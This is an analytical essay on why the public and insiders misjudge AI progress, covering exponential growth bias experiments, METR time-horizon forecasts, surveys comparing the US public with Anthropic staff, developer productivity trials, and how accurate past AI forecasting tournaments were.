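METR's figures, a 27-hour time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, lead to very different forecasts depending on how a person extends them. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every d months, its value after t months is:

x(t) = x₀ × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

If the doubling continues for a year, the horizon will be 27 × 2<sup>12/3.6</sup>, or about 272 hours.

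Many people would guess far less, because they add a fixed amount for each period instead of doubling. The last doubling took the horizon from 13.5 hours to 27 in 3.6 months. Adding another 13.5 hours for every 3.6 months of the coming year gives 27 + 3.33 × 13.5 = 72 hours. Someone who reasons this way would expect a 272-hour horizon to take about five and a half years.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who define it as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions, or treat a curve as if it were a straight line.

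### The experiments of the 1970s

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the founding study in 1975. They showed people a rising series of numbers, such as a pollution index, and asked them to predict a later value intuitively. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half the value the researchers considered correct.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), give an example of such a series: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continued growth gives 22,026 for 1980. They summarise the 1975 results with a model in which people replace the true growth factor with a smaller one:

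perceived factor = α × (true factor)<sup>β</sup>

For most people, α was close to 1, and β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a yearly factor of 2.7 shrinks to 1.2, and the prediction for 1980 is about 400. The same two researchers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that longer series did not help.

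People predicted much better when the series fell instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students series of falling numbers and told them to assume that nothing would stop the decline. About a quarter of the students predicted correctly, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. A rising trend can often be restated as a falling one. For example, as a population grows, the land per person shrinks. But part of the improvement arises because a falling series cannot go below zero, which leaves less room for error.

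### A flawed study and what survives

Other researchers had cited the 1975 study at least 320 times by January 2022. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called it "seriously flawed" despite its continuing influence.

One weakness is that five numbers do not determine how a series continues, so the "correct" answer of 22,026 is only one of many that fit. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and reaches 4,353 in 1980. That is about a fifth of the "correct" answer, so anyone who gave it would have counted as grossly underestimating the growth.

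Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, disputed the model, arguing that people extrapolate with polynomials instead of a weakened exponential. Timmers and Wagenaar had already objected to an earlier version of this idea because polynomials would make falling series drop too fast, whereas people expected them to drop too slowly.

Better experiments than the 1975 study also show the bias. They either state the growth rate, which leaves only one right answer, or ask about growth that has already happened. In the doctoral dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked 455 people how much a $1 bank deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six yearly rates and guessed without a calculator. Of those shown a 10% rate, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. Everyone shown a 50% rate guessed too low for 40 years. Their median error implies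 a typical answer of about $135, when the correct sum is about $11 million.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. A belief that the epidemic would soon level off cannot explain the underestimate of growth, because the question was about the past.

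The direction of the error holds up, but its size varies too much with the task to justify applying a β of 0.2 to a forecast about AI.

### Doubling times, charts and training

The wording of a growth rate makes a large difference to people's predictions. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people to predict the number of infections in an epidemic. One group saw a daily growth rate and another saw the equivalent doubling time, with 111 to 116 answers for each version.

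| Description of growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of people who showed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

Counting doublings is easier than compounding a percentage, so METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is a better figure to publish than the equivalent growth rate of 21% a month. But two thirds of the people who saw the shorter doubling time in Schonger and Sele's study still showed the bias, and the paper notes that participants were highly educated and aware of it.

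People were even worse at judging the effect of slower growth. When Schonger and Sele asked what would change if daily growth fell from 26% to 9%, 94% of those who saw growth rates showed the bias, as did 87% of those who saw doubling times. The same mistake could affect debates about slowing AI down. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon after a year would be about 89 hours instead of 272.

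Logarithmic charts also help with prediction. Each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so exponential growth becomes a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale and mathematical knowledge each reduced the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people made predictions from 20 charts each. They underestimated most on ordinary charts that showed an epidemic at a later stage, and came close to the right answer on logarithmic charts in some conditions.

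However, a reader may mistake the straight line on a logarithmic chart for linear growth. Economists quoted in Iowa State University's *BBC discusses Bhattacharya paper* suspected that logarithmic charts in the news had made the spread of COVID-19 look less severe than it was. A chart of AI progress should therefore state some of its values as text, such as "27 hours now, 272 in a year".

A short lesson can reduce both problems. After researchers taught humanities and science students about the two scales, both groups made fewer mistakes, although students with more mathematical training improved more. Cordes, Foltice and Langer note in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that calculators prevent arithmetic errors but don't help people who misunderstand what to calculate. Their participants, who earned money for accurate answers, also strongly overestimated their accuracy, and people who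 feel sure of an intuitive forecast have little reason to use a calculator.

### Experiments about AI

Meikle and Bonner applied this research to AI in *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024). According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they ran two experiments with several hundred people in the United States and concluded that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate AI. They also found that people reject unwelcome conclusions about AI, even ones that follow from their own estimates of its growth. One question, which measured feelings about a forecast rather than forecasting ability, asked participants to imagine that AI had equalled human intelligence in 20 years' time and to say how positive they felt about that.

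The press page quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times is worth more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times more. In the old chessboard puzzle, the number of grains doubles on each of the 64 squares, and Teichman and Zamir (2022) give the total as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The doubled penny's value in cents is one more than that number. A penny reaches $184 billion after only about 44 doublings, and the other 20 multiply the sum by roughly a million. The error does not affect the experiments.

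Meikle's dissertation reports six earlier studies in more detail, and they give mixed support to the idea that the bias affects judgements of AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do, or had first done, various tasks. By Meikle's account, computers had completed four of these tasks between 2015 and 2017, including beating a professional at poker. For these four, the median answers ranged from 2020 to 2030, and 5% to 15% of people said "never", depending on the task. These people were clearly out of date, but they may simply have missed the news, and the study doesn't show that they had extended a trend incorrectly.

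In a second study, Meikle asked 388 people questions from earlier surveys of AI experts. Their median dates were earlier than the experts', although Meikle had predicted later ones. They gave 2040 for an even chance of machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, compared with the experts' 2045. For an even chance of a computer passing for a human in an hour-long typed conversation, known as a Turing test, they gave 2030, compared with 2040. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered several years earlier, but it shows no sign that the public expected slower progress.

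In another study, 802 people rated the intelligence of computers relative to humans or chimpanzees and chose a yearly growth rate for computer intelligence, from 1% to 250%. They then saw what their two answers implied after 50 years. For example, someone who rated humans 1,000 times as intelligent as computers and chose 50% growth would read that computers would become about 600,000 times as intelligent as humans. People who saw comparisons with humans rated their agreement with the result at 4.29 on average, barely above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Meikle treats this reluctance as a bias. It could also be reasonable, because someone who thinks computers are improving by 50% a year may not expect that rate to last 50 years, and intelligence has no agreed unit that can be multiplied.

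The last study varied the growth rate directly. Meikle told 909 people that computers would soon replace or help humans in 50,000 of the 125 million US jobs, and that this number would then rise each year by either a further 50,000, 10% or 50%. People rated their agreement with a claim that computers would reach essentially all jobs by a certain year. Average agreement was 3.99 with the constant increase and 3.63 with 50% growth, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The claim for 50% growth named 2055, but at that rate computers would reach every job by 2038, so people who accepted the rate should have found it easy to agree. However, the claims also mentioned either mass poverty or widespread prosperity, which people may have doubted for other reasons.

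No one appears to have directly replicated the AI experiments. The evidence that people misjudge compound growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this is why they misjudge AI.

### From the bias to a forecast

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that people underestimate AI because they expect linear trends, while AI's trends are exponential. It points out that a quantity doubling twice a year grows by a factor of a million in a decade. At that rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to single tasks of 27 million hours, or about 13,500 years of full-time work. The argument holds only if the measured quantity grows exponentially, keeps doing so, and matters in proportion to its size.

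Whether growth is exponential depends on the measure. A benchmark score cannot keep doubling because it stops at 100%. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of task length goes with a gain of about five points, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Someone who predicts the same gain in index points every year is therefore also predicting exponential growth in task length, and will be right if the trend continues.

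Growth also has to last. Most exponential growth in the real world eventually runs into a limit, and Schonger and Sele note that a logistic curve may describe it better in the long run. This S-shaped curve rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at half its maximum and then levels off:

x(t) = L / (1 + c × 2<sup>−t/d</sup>)

L is the ceiling, c sets how far below it the curve starts, and d is close to the doubling time while the ceiling is still far away. Suppose, only for illustration, that time horizons have a ceiling of 216 hours. With c = 7 and d = 3.27 months, the curve was at 13.5 hours 3.6 months ago and is at 27 hours today, the same values that steady doubling gives.

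| Time from now | Adding the same gain | Continued doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 1 year | 72 | 272 | 139 |
| 2 years | 117 | 2,743 | 207 |
| 3 years | 162 | 27,648 | 215 |

If the S-curve is right, both simple forecasts are off by about a factor of two after one year, in opposite directions. After three years, the linear forecast is 25% too low and the exponential one is 128 times too high. Someone who had learned to correct for exponential growth bias would do far worse than someone who had never heard of it. They could not have seen this in past data, because the S-curve and steady doubling differ by less than 4% over the previous seven months, and METR's measurements are often off by a factor of two.

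Some researchers believe that growth in AI capabilities has already begun to slow. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, an ICML 2026 conference paper, fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds that its steepest point is in the past. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* dismissed an earlier version as "exponential blindness". That label does not show that the paper is wrong, because fitting an S-curve is a hypothesis about the data, not a failure of intuition.

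Later measurements are a better test, and so far they favour the critics. In December 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was a little under five hours. If an S-curve in hours had already passed its steepest point by then, its ceiling would have been below ten hours. By November 2026, public models had reached 27 hours, although partly on new tasks. Growth may still level off later, but the early slowdown did not happen.

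In the discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one participant observes that most attempts to predict when a particular exponential trend will flatten are far off. Another replies that a model that includes the flattening is still better than one that doesn't, because the trend will eventually flatten. A forecaster can account for these points by giving ranges for the ceiling and the date of steepest growth, or by saying that both are too distant to affect the forecast.

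A forecaster who correctly projects task length may still overestimate or underestimate the consequences. For a firm whose longest job takes 40 hours, a rise in the time horizon from 27 hours to 54 could matter a great deal, while a further rise to 272 might change nothing unless the agents also became more reliable. A forecaster who counts only today's uses could underestimate AI's effect on the economy. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it cannot yet do.

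## Other biases in public judgement of AI

People can calculate growth correctly and still misjudge AI. They may dislike the answer, change what counts as intelligence, rely on an old system, read too much into one case or misjudge how much AI has helped them. Each habit is a bias when it makes judgements wrong in a predictable direction, but each is sensible in some circumstances.

### Rejecting unwelcome conclusions

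Motivated reasoning means demanding much less evidence for conclusions one likes than for conclusions one dislikes. Meikle told the University of Kansas that most people don't want to live in a world where AI is smarter than they are, and so conclude that it won't happen. The effect appears most often where the facts are ambiguous. Meikle gives the example of someone with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer who thinks back over years of good health and estimates the risk at 20%.

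Meikle and Bonner found that people reject forecasts even when these are based on growth rates they supplied themselves. This is better evidence of bias than disbelief in forecasts based on someone else's figures, which people could reject because they distrust the figures. Participants could still have doubted their own rates after seeing what they implied.

Second thoughts of that kind can be reasonable. If a 5 kg puppy kept doubling its weight every month, it would weigh about 20 tonnes after a year, and anyone who works this out should stop assuming that the growth rate will continue. Researchers could distinguish good sense from wishful thinking by attaching the same numbers to a welcome outcome. A person who accepts a 50-year projection when it ends in cures for cancer, but rejects it when it ends in mass unemployment, is probably reasoning from preference.

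In a survey of about 9,700 users of Anthropic's Claude, more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs (The New Indian Express, *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*). Respondents worried more about junior colleagues than about themselves. It is hard to tell whether this is wishful thinking. It could be, but employers are often slow to reorganise work, and experienced staff may really be safer.

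People who expect dramatic change are also prone to bias. *Motivated reasoning confirmation bias and AI risk theory*, a forum essay, argues that justified confidence on narrow questions tends to spread to the larger questions that depend on them. A researcher who knows exactly how one training method fails may become too sure of how the whole technology will turn out.

### Redefining intelligence after a machine succeeds

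The AI effect is people's tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

This habit can hide any amount of progress. Suppose that in 2015 a sceptic listed ten tasks as requiring real intelligence, and that AI systems have since mastered seven. AI would score seven out of ten on the original list. But if the sceptic crossed off each task once a machine mastered it, AI would score zero out of the remaining three, and would have scored zero at every earlier date too.

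Most of the evidence for the AI effect is anecdotal. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described in 1979 how critics greeted each new achievement by saying that it wasn't thinking. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published more systematic evidence in 2023. In their experiments, people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. The experiments measured how people see humanity, so they only indirectly support the claim that people redefine intelligence.

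Sometimes people are right to abandon a test of machine intelligence, because the test was a bad one. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do little else. The match showed that a program could win at chess without general intelligence, so it was right to stop using chess as a test for it. AI researchers likewise retire benchmarks such as MMLU when scores approach the ceiling. Such a revision is easier to trust if the person making it also says, before the next result, what would change their mind.

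### Judging AI by an old or weak model

Many people judge AI by a system well behind the best, because they tried it once and gave up or use only a free version. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the leading models of a year ago had horizons about a tenth as long as those of today's leading models.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an average manager, who uses AI as a search engine and to write emails, with an Anthropic employee who spends all day watching models improve. The manager finds AI mildly useful and doesn't understand the hype. AI companies also work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that outsiders cannot observe. The manager and the employee are a columnist's illustrations, though, not survey respondents.

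*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a pair of surveys comparing US adults with Anthropic's staff. One question covered eight tasks, ranging from routine email to a Nobel-level discovery. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, 56% of the Americans who regularly used AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of the eight by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Using AI may have raised people's expectations, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to try it.

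About a quarter of both the public and Anthropic's staff thought that current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. This also counts against outdated experience as the main explanation, because people picturing an old chatbot should rate today's AI lower than the staff do. TecnoAndroid concludes that privileged access to models cannot by itself explain why the two groups expect such different futures. The match is not decisive, because some Americans may underrate AI after using a disappointing chatbot while others overrate it because of headlines, and these errors could cancel out in the average.

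An old or weak model is the right one to judge by if it is the one a person will use. A school that can afford only a free chatbot should base its homework policy on what that chatbot does for its pupils. But the school would be wrong to assume that a pharmaceutical company with a large AI budget faces the same limits.

### Reading too much into one case

A single spectacular failure or success is a poor guide to an AI system whose abilities are uneven. Human skills tend to go together. Someone who can prove theorems can almost always count the letters in a word, so it would be alarming if a mathematician couldn't. AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find very hard.

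The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expect the same tasks to be easy or hard for AI as for humans. In their experiments, participants took a failure on a task that is easy for humans, or a success on one that is hard for humans, as strong evidence of the system's overall ability. They also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer that was unlike what a person might have said than after an equally unhelpful answer that was more humanlike.

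How far one failure should change a judgement depends on how much more common that failure is among bad performers than among good ones. As an invented example, suppose a client thinks there is a 50% chance that a tax adviser is competent, and then sees the adviser make a simple addition error. If 1% of competent advisers and 20% of incompetent ones would make that error, the chance that this one is competent falls to about 5%. Now suppose the client also gives an AI system a 50% chance of being good at tax, and it makes an equally silly mistake. If 30% of good systems and 40% of bad ones would make that mistake, the chance that this one is good falls only to about 43%. A client who reacts to both mistakes in the same way will therefore misjudge the adviser, the AI system or both.

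A model's successes also mislead people. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from what a language model gets right or wrong to where else it might succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because they misjudged what it was good at.

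A single case is enough to show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that an AI system can find such a counterexample, and one leaked password disproves a promise that an agent never leaks passwords.

### Misreading one's own experience

People who use AI every day can still misjudge how much it helps them, because they never see how long the same job would have taken without it. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task.

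Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also expected time savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

A task that takes 60 minutes without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with it. A developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would have thought the task needed 89 minutes without AI, about 50% longer than it really did.

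The trial is now out of date as a measure of AI, because it tested early-2025 models on code that their users already knew thoroughly. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

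METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. For example, if AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, the true saving is 20%. If the developer holds back 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only the remaining 80 and measures a saving of 12.5%.

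METR therefore thinks that the second trial probably understates the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against citing the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost, since METR did not claim that.

Workers' later estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median worker reported that AI had tripled their speed and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can grow more than value because people start doing jobs that weren't worth the time before. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have lowered their answers because they remembered the 2025 trial, but that does not show that everyone else's answers were too high. Looking back, respondents estimated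 that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. The trial in which AI slowed developers down was running that month, but the survey covered different people and kinds of work.

Records of finished work don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing fraction of the days that contributors worked, the estimate for a contributor's changes that day exceeded 24 hours. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the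 old. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

People can reasonably trust their own impression of whether AI speeds up their work when the work is repetitive and somebody counts the results. A clerk who processed 40 insurance forms a day for years and now processes 60, with no more complaints, has a fair comparison. Programmers whose tasks all differ lack such a comparison, but they still have a good reason to use AI if it makes the work less tiring, whether or not it saves time.

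### What the public and insiders expect

Anthropic's surveys are useful for comparing expectations because the public and Anthropic's staff answered mostly the same questions at about the same time. Morning Consult polled 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026, and 1,334 of Anthropic's staff answered an internal poll from 9 to 12 August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. For the last row of the table, the researchers converted each person's answers into a rate of economic growth.

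| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a study | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
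| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The public and staff agree about the present but disagree about the speed of change. Between 19% and 40% of the public, depending on the task, thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff. The public still expected economic growth of 5.4%, well over twice last year's US rate of 2.2%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

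Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to share a view of how the labour market works but start from different beliefs about AI. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, adds that beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to the gap in expected growth.

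Pew Research Center's April 2025 comparison of the public with AI experts found that the experts were more optimistic. In figures reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy the figures were 69% and 21%, and for medical care 84% and 44%. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts.

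The experts Pew surveyed were less worried about jobs than the public, but Anthropic's staff are more pessimistic than the public. IT之家 reports that most of the staff expect US unemployment above 12% in 2030, while most American workers expect about 8% or less. The questions and dates differ, but experts do not share a single view that could be used to measure the public's error.

People can also believe that AI will be powerful without welcoming it, so concern about AI does not imply a low opinion of what it can do. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. According to Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, the public's main fears include that AI will erode human abilities and that nobody can control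 it.

A 2026 study by Philipp Brauner and colleagues separates forecasts from values more explicitly. About 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 scenarios for how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable they were. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. In their overall judgements, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. Neither weighting is a mistake, since two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

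### Why a gap does not show who is biased

A disagreement between two groups doesn't show which one is wrong. The public may be too slow to recognize what is coming, the staff may be overenthusiastic, or both groups may be wrong.

The percentages also measure how many people agree, not how sure they are, so a group in which 91% say "yes" has not forecast a probability of 91%. If everyone answered "yes" to anything more likely than not, all of them would say yes to a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 if they knew it had a 60% chance, and none would if they knew it had a 40% chance.

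People may also interpret the question differently. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but someone who counts the proof of a famous conjecture as Nobel-level may think AI has already reached that level, while someone who has a new drug or law of physics in mind may think it hasn't.

Anthropic's staff do have relevant knowledge that most people lack. They have larger budgets for using AI and often try unreleased models, according to IT之家. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, puts the company about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI. But some of what the staff have learned may not apply to other workers. Anthropic has acknowledged in other research that its engineers are privileged, with early access to tools and work in a relatively stable field. A plumber, for example, cannot hand over as much work to a model as an engineer can, however good the model becomes.

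The staff also have a financial interest, because Anthropic sells Claude and the company's value depends on what people think AI will do. This gives staff a reason to believe in rapid progress and the company a reason to publicise that belief, though this does not make the belief false. Some of what insiders predict, such as mass unemployment or catastrophe, could bring regulation that hurts the business, although Axios notes that critics hear such warnings as hypocrisy or as marketing through fear.

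Selection is harder to correct for than incentives. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to an AI company, and those who change their minds are more likely to leave, so the staff's agreement is weaker evidence than 1,334 independent opinions would be. Technical workers elsewhere are a fairer, though imperfect, comparison. TecnoAndroid reports that Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and that the regular AI users among them expected 40%. Both figures are far closer to the general public's 28% than to the staff's 75%. Anthropic could learn more by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later.

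### Errors in both directions

The best evidence that the public has underestimated AI progress comes from people's own accounts. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans in March 2026 said AI was developing faster than they had expected. They may misremember what they expected, and the poll had no earlier forecasts to check against. Expectations are also still rising. When Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question with 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected such a discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August, NDTV reports.

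Other evidence points to overestimation. The quarter of each group who thought AI could already run a study like a professional probably overestimated it for most fields. Even the newer models that Epoch AI graded by hand in November fell short of its standard for research employees. Mathematics may be an exception, since AI systems had by then produced many publishable proofs.

Experts have also overestimated how much AI other people use. In Pew's 2025 report, 79% of AI experts thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did, according to CoinGeek's *Pew Research data reveals truth about AI usage* (2025). The experts may have been partly right, because people do not always notice the AI in a spam filter or a map. But 98% of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public, so they were probably generalising from their own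 habits.

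## How accurate past AI forecasts were

Nobody knows yet whether Anthropic's staff or the public have made more accurate predictions about 2030. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed are more informative, because researchers can compare the stated probabilities with what happened.

### Calibration, accuracy and boldness

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should occur. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the outcomes, and a common measure of it is the Brier score:

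Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Boldness is how far a forecaster's probabilities are from 50%, regardless of their accuracy.

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events. Fifty look likely, and 45 of those happen. The other 50 look unlikely, and five of those happen.

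| Forecaster | Likely events | Unlikely events | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Well informed | 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | No | 0.098 |

The overconfident forecaster is far more accurate than the timid one, despite being poorly calibrated. Events that the overconfident forecaster gives a 99% chance happen only 90% of the time. The timid forecaster's predictions are perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

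In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, a group of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on many questions) had given this a 2.3% chance, and a group of experts had given it 8.6%. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is about 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1.

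The two scores are similar even though the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely, because Brier scores for different small probabilities differ little when the event happens. Neither score is strong evidence about calibration. About one in 43 of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen, and this could have been one of them.

### The 2022 tournament

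Both olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of these had known answers by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

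| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (many school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The participants therefore did not consistently underestimate new technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts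 more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

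The choice of questions gave those rules some advantage. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where it is hard to improve on a forecast of "more of the same". Even so, the result is some evidence against trusting an expert's intuition over a trend line.

The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risks to trust. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The participants who did best on the 38 short-run questions did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. With so few questions and such small differences in skill, the analysis could have failed to detect a modest link. The answers to the next large batch of questions are due in 2030.

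### When one cause produces several misses

Both groups thought four AI results were unlikely, and all four happened, which looks like strong evidence of bad calibration. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures (9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1% × 2.3%) and about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures.

But the results were not independent, because all of them depended on how quickly language models improved. At the other extreme, if any progress fast enough for an olympiad gold would also have produced the three benchmark scores, the chance of all four results is the chance of the gold alone, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The true figures lie between this extreme and full independence. Because the four results share a cause, they do little to show whether an expert who gave rapid progress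 a 1-in-12 chance was badly calibrated or just unlucky.

Repeated rounds of forecasting are better evidence, because forecasters can learn from one round before the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the results fell in the far upper tail of their predicted ranges. The machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for their errors.

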